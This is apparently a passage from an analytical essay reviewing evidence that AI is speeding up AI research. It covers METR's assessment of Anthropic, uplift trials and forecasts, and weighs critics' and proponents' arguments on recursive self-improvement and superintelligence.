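Most evidence on *u* comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and people are poor judges of this. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take, and value, meaning how much more useful work gets done. Speed can overstate the benefit when people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues put the survey's self-reported gains at 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A 1.4-fold increase in research effort over 16 points would give a strength of 0.14, which is within Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2.

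METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative.

Anthropic has published some less subjective data. In *When AI builds itself*, it reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

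Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, so Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much research output had grown. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. The estimate depends heavily on his assumption about the code, because AI can easily write long programs where a person would have written short ones.

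Cunningham and colleagues wanted a randomised trial that measured how much researchers gain from a more capable model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

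Fable 5 scores about seven points more than Opus 4.6 on the Epoch index, so the speed-up is about 9 per cent per point. This may match the earlier figure only by coincidence, since the earlier figure came from self-reports about engineering work in general. Making a program faster is also the kind of task AI does best, because AI can check its progress with a timer. A trial on choosing research questions might give a much lower figure.

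### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For the November assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

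The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

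Unreleased models account for part of the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that capability jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise grew at its old pace.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If this means 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

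Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The 80 per cent is therefore a judgement by people who saw the data, and readers can't reproduce it.

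News reports left out some of the qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and measures of success.

### A doubled pace and a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

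Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each used to account for half, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months, sustaining the pace might take about ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

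Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold uplift doesn't show that it will compound. Ten times the labour raises research effort only about 3.2-fold if labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes. That is less than the fourfold increase in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which gave a feedback strength of 0.56. The feedback could still be above the threshold if *r* is higher than they assumed, or if most of the gain came with the latest models.

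### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

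In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

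In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

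The statement shows what Anthropic expects, but it adds no new measurement to METR's. The threshold also doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, since Anthropic would still meet it if AI doubled the pace of progress and the pace never rose again.

### What benchmarks leave out

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that METR's evidence comes largely from benchmark problems whose answers a computer can check, and that METR does not say which tests it used. He accepts that training models on such problems has produced real gains in programming and mathematics, but argues that these gains don't show progress in the other abilities self-improvement would need.

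Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Its designers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design, run and evaluate experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the work. The agents could do the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously stopped working. Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone picking up its own speaker, because the agents repeated themselves and did not look for new ideas.

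This is a good reason to doubt that agents could soon run AI research alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate, because Anthropic's researchers still chose the questions and dropped the bad ideas. Agents that can only do the engineering could still make those researchers much faster. But if people must keep making these choices, they may become the bottleneck as everything else speeds up.

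Benchmark scores could also rise faster than useful ability. METR acknowledges this by restricting itself to well-specified tasks. Its other evidence might have helped settle the question, but Anthropic removed much of it.

### What a doubled pace shows

METR's figure is an average over about a year. It shows that the pace rose, but not whether it will fall back, stay the same or keep rising. The table shows three possible paths and measures each year's progress in years of progress at the old pace.

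| What happens next | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace returns to normal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The pace stays doubled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

If the old trend was exponential, the top row shows a one-time gain, the middle row shows a steeper exponential, and the bottom row shows super-exponential growth. The first measurement is the same in all three.

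A one-time gain could come from a single unusually large model or one new training method. Some of the measured acceleration may also reflect a slow start to the comparison period. METR's baseline begins six months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models had already made progress faster.

A total's growth rate can also rise for a while without any feedback, as its faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of the leading AI companies' combined revenue. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. If both companies kept to those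 rates, combined growth would approach tenfold a year and then level off.

Another year of data would be enough to tell the rows of the table apart, but real differences may be smaller than the ones shown there. If the pace rose only from 2 to 2.4 times the old rate, a confidence interval as wide as METR's would be too wide to show a change. Several consecutive measurements would help, especially if other developers' models showed the same pattern. Even then, as Ord warns, measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth is singular.

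A rising pace alone would also not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because companies keep adding chips and researchers. To separate these causes, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software's efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

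METR could also repeat its randomised trial with each new model. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a seven-point gain has to raise research effort 2.9-fold to reach the threshold. The pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up on one task. If the same seven-point gain produced a twofold and then a threefold speed-up in later trials on a wider range of research, the feedback would be getting stronger. Results that stayed near 1.8 would suggest a faster pace without self-sustaining acceleration.

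Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Forecasts and researchers' views

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent.

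The pace has not tripled, and METR's estimate for all developers is only 1.4-fold, so these forecasts may still prove reasonable. But if Anthropic went from no measurable acceleration to 1.9-fold within about a year, 8 per cent looks low. Some well-informed people also expected a smaller speed-up in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, predicted only 1.15- to 1.3-fold, according to Mowshowitz.

More recent forecasts are bolder. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. After METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken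 over, which Salvaggio disputes.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured, and published the interviews in March 2026. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at programming first and then move on to AI research. The researchers agreed much less about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

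The interviews don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and many were recommended by others or had already written about the subject. The difference between academics' and company researchers' answers is also hard to interpret, because company researchers can see unreleased models and internal data but work for firms that benefit from high expectations.

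AI has since partly followed the path that the interviewees described. Some had expected it to progress from programming tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could beat human researchers on some optimisation problems, even when the researchers had up to 40 hours, though models still did badly at complicated debugging.

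Seventeen interviewees also expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for their own use. This would make the feedback harder to measure from outside, since METR's estimate already depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released.

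## Does the case for superintelligence fail without an explosion?

Superintelligence could arrive soon even if AI progress never becomes self-sustaining. In an online discussion of Thorstad's paper criticizing the singularity hypothesis, a reader objected that an AI could become dangerous without ever improving itself. The reader took the paper to mean that people needn't worry much about dangerous AI if the hypothesis is false. Thorstad replied that the paper doesn't draw that conclusion. He wrote that arguments for AI risk that don't rely on an explosion need separate treatment, and that he claims only that they are harder to make.

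To conclude that superintelligence is not coming soon, a critic would also have to show that it is far beyond human-level AI and that only faster-than-exponential growth could close the gap quickly. The second claim is false as a general rule, because exponential growth could also close the gap quickly if it were steep enough. The first is harder to argue about because nobody has measured the gap.

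### Weak and strong hypotheses

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson begin *Rebooting the Singularity* with a looser hypothesis than Thorstad's. It predicts a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. They distinguish a strong version, which needs demanding assumptions about growth, from a weak version, which needs much less demanding ones. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the arguments for it are considerably more forceful and the objections less compelling. They also defend the strong version, with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model.

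Thorstad's objections lose much of their force against a modest prediction. Even with an *r* of 0.7, software in Forethought's example improved about thirtyfold in under a year, and a bottleneck can still leave room for a tenfold speed-up. A modest prediction also needs less evidence, because faster progress is hardly an extraordinary claim now that METR has measured it at Anthropic.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* shares this view with *Rebooting the Singularity*. After considering the recent philosophical criticism, it concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety within a short time.

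But a change that matters for safety can fall far short of superintelligence. An AI that could help someone build a biological weapon would be very worrying even if it were worse than most people at running a company. The weak hypothesis is easier to defend partly because it predicts less, so a critic could accept it, support strict precautions, and still expect superintelligence to take many decades.

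### Ten times as fast

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives a simple example of fast progress without an explosion. If AI capability would follow the curve *A*(*t*) with people doing all the research, a tenfold speed-up from recursive self-improvement makes it follow *A*(10*t*) instead.

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, a tenfold speed-up makes *k* ten times as large and leaves *p* unchanged. Growth is faster but keeps its shape, whether linear or exponential, and an S-curve reaches the same ceiling sooner. The speed-up therefore doesn't depend on the value of *p*, but it also can't take AI beyond what human researchers would eventually have achieved.

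If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will take about 2.6 years to go from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. At ten times the speed, growth would still be exponential, but the time horizon would double every 13 days and reach 2,000 hours in about three months.

Ord gives several reasons why faster progress would be dangerous in itself. Capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, company deliberation and society's ability to respond. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A company's lead would also matter more, because a rival three months behind would be missing as much progress as a rival two and a half years behind today. That makes it more likely that one company wins outright.

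None of this shows that a tenfold speed-up is achievable. Under the assumptions Cotra used for a doubled pace, going ten times as fast would require methods to improve 19 times as fast. That would take about 360 times as much labour, and more as the easier ideas run out.

AI companies might eventually run enough AI researchers to supply this. But if labour and computing power are strong complements, even unlimited labour may only double research effort. Sufficiently tight bottlenecks can therefore prevent a large speed-up as well as an explosion.

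### Superintelligence without a feedback loop

Progress could also continue at today's pace for long enough to reach superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to get there from human-level AI: using more computing power, discovering a new approach to AI, combining large numbers of AI agents, and relying on recursive improvement. Several of these could happen at once, and only the last is a feedback loop by definition.

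Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. That standard is demanding for a single machine but more natural for a collection of machines.

They also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. If that growth continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. A company that can run one copy of an AI system today could then run ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth.

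If investment stops growing, their more modest estimate is that the cost of running a given AI system would fall about fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization", in which today's AI abilities become cheap and abundant even if the best systems stop getting more capable.

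But a huge number of AI copies would not necessarily be superintelligent. In a discussion of Thorstad's paper, one commenter conceded that nothing said so far established that machines would be orders of magnitude smarter than humans, but thought this might matter little in practice because AI could still supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. More labour is a more plausible substitute for greater intelligence when the work divides easily, such as checking thousands of possible drugs, than when a problem needs one deep idea.

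Extra computing power could instead make each system more capable. Genewein and colleagues don't know by how much, and think capability could grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between. They also note that more advanced systems might need far more computing power to run, or companies might use much of it for research, either of which would leave less for additional copies.

This route doesn't assume that growth will accelerate, but it still requires a lot of growth. Tenfold growth a year for a decade is an increase of ten orders of magnitude, more than Chalmers's limited number of generations required. Anyone who doubts that exponential trends can last that long has reason to doubt this one, especially the part that depends on ever larger investments. Still, the forecast extends trends that have already lasted about a decade, whereas an explosion would require a new pattern of progress.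 If the trend continued for only three more years, it would still bring a thousandfold increase.

The route may also soon involve feedback. Algorithms have improved threefold a year while research effort has grown rapidly. If companies can't keep hiring at that rate, AI will have to do more of the research to maintain the trend. RSI could then sustain exponential growth without ever making it faster than exponential.

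### How far a burst would go

Critics can fairly reply that a burst of progress might be fast and still end well short of superintelligence, so anyone who predicts superintelligence needs to estimate how far the burst would go. Some accounts require it to go a long way. Chalmers compares the distance to the gap between a person and a mouse. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who have also defended the idea of an explosion, require machines to become 100 to 1,000 times more intelligent than people.

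Davidson and Houlden give the most detailed estimate for software. In more than half of their simulations, at least three years of progress happened in one year, and in some, at least ten years did. They count three years of progress as roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and ten years as a ten-billion-fold gain. Genewein and colleagues expect the same ten-billion-fold gain from a decade of ordinary growth.

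We can convert these gains into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index using the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. A thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would add 37 to 45 points, three to four times the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. A ten-billion-fold gain would add more than 120. But nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get, or whether the calibration holds that far beyond existing models.

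If the distance to superintelligence is long, it matters more than the size of the burst. The table measures this distance in years of progress at the old pace. In the two middle columns, progress returns to the old pace after one fast year.

| Distance to superintelligence | Three years of progress in one year | Ten years of progress in one year | Lasting tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | 6 months | 6 months |
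| 20 years | 18 years | 11 years | 2 years |
| 50 years | 48 years | 41 years | 5 years |

A burst that ends before AI reaches superintelligence saves the same number of years however far there is to go, two in the first case and nine in the second. So critics who think superintelligence is 50 years away can accept either burst and barely change their forecast. People who think it is five years away have much more reason to care, even if they agree with the critics about growth exponents, diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

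Davidson and Houlden's assumptions also limit software progress to between 6 and 16 years' worth, starting from AI that can do all AI research. If superintelligence is 20 years of progress beyond that point, better software alone can't reach it, however fast the software improves. Companies would also need more or better chips.

That range is largely a guess. The comparison with the human brain suggests that AI training could become much more efficient, but it doesn't establish how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency. Defenders of a burst have given critics the estimate they asked for, but the part that matters most for superintelligence has the least evidence.

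### Efficiency without broad ability

Even if software progress accelerated forever, it might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which helps it produce things of value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research.

Whether broad capability accelerates depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to it. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency raises broad capability by *s* per cent. Broad capability then grows at *s* times the rate of efficiency. If *s* is constant, the two accelerate together. If *s* falls as software improves, broad capability needs stronger feedback to accelerate:

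strength of the feedback + percentage change in *s* per 1 per cent rise in efficiency > 1

Economists call the second term a superelasticity. Suppose the feedback has a strength of 1.2, enough for efficiency to accelerate, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency lowers *s* by 0.3 per cent. The total is 0.9, so growth in broad capability slows. The table starts *s* at 1 and gives both growth rates as multiples of their starting values.

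| Efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Growth rate of broad capability | Level of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 0.25 | 27 |
| infinite | infinite | 0 | 28 |

In this example, efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time, but broad capability never reaches 29 times its starting level. The two measures are not "similar" in Ord's sense. A critic could therefore accept the strongest prediction about efficiency and still deny that it leads to superintelligence.

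Cunningham and colleagues think a fall in *s* is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Larger models might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, even while a shortage of data held back other practical abilities. But the researchers call their clean division a strong simplification, since progress in mathematics and programming would affect the economy and might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

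They argue that the evidence so far points to a constant *s*. But they measure capability with the Epoch index, which can't reveal much about abilities that benchmarks leave out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, treats the spread of gains from AI research to other fields as an open problem.

### Patel and his objectors

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gains will spread. In November 2026 he published an essay arguing that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence by 2030, and many people objected. He answered some of the objections in a conversation with a colleague, Max Farrens, published as *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

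A reader named Jim wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel mostly agreed about present systems. He said AI is still worse than people at almost everything and is less productive because it lacks basic learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't replace his video editor.

His forecast depends on AI being good at AI research, even if today's AI isn't good at most jobs. He thinks the results of AI research, like those of mathematics, are unusually easy to check. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so he is predicting about six years of progress in one, which is between the three and ten years in Davidson and Houlden's results. After that year, he expects AI to be generally capable in the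 way people are, and on track to surpass them at everything.

Patel's forecast doesn't require decades of exponential growth, or infinite growth at any date. But his comparison with the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 can also support his critics. By his account, that progress left AI worse than people at almost everything, so another gain of the same size might still leave it behind. The earlier progress also came with enormous increases in computing power. Chips take time to make, so most of the progress in the fast year he forecasts would have to come from better methods and data.

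Cindy Wu, another objector, argued that most of the difficulty in building general AI is in turning vague goals into scores that systems can't cheat on. AI can improve a score only after someone has defined it, and defining it takes data and training environments. Wu accused Patel of assuming that AI would simply automate this work.

Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others include how fast an AI learns an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that methods found in one field often work in others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also generates images well. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming,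 and the same approach became useful much more widely.

Patel described a study of data and model design that he funded and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, worked on. It compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in other subjects, so Patel expects automated researchers to be able to do it too.

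The study answers part of Wu's objection by suggesting that AI could automate much of the work on data for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But public datasets don't show how much private data AI companies buy from experts, or how hard it is to build training environments for work such as editing a video or managing a team. Patel's examples of methods that spread show that a breakthrough in AI research can have very general effects. But these methods are among the most successful in the field, so they don't show how often breakthroughs have such effects.

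### Wrong about speed or wrong about direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts much of the scepticism about forecasts like Patel's but denies that it justifies complacency. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions. The first is that within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each prediction combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go.

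Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and, like Thorstad, starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he argues that even the best sceptical arguments show at most that the predictions are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction in which AI is heading. Self-improvement might be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual.

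Most arguments about diminishing returns and bottlenecks predict slower progress rather than none, so AI could still become superintelligent without an explosion. But someone who expects superintelligence in four years should make very different plans from someone who expects it in 80. And if the ceiling on AI capability is low enough, AI will never become superintelligent.

Williams knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so he thinks sceptics have to accept that it might be right and give that possibility heavy weight in collective decisions. He also thinks the forecasting record on AI capabilities seems to favour its proponents over many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo,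 who later led the work on the forecast "AI 2027", wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well.

This record is a good reason to distrust low probabilities for particular AI achievements in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because AI improves fastest on tests like the Olympiad, which have clear questions and answers that people can check. A forecaster who was right about the Olympiad could still be wrong about whether AI will make similar gains in work that nobody knows how to score.
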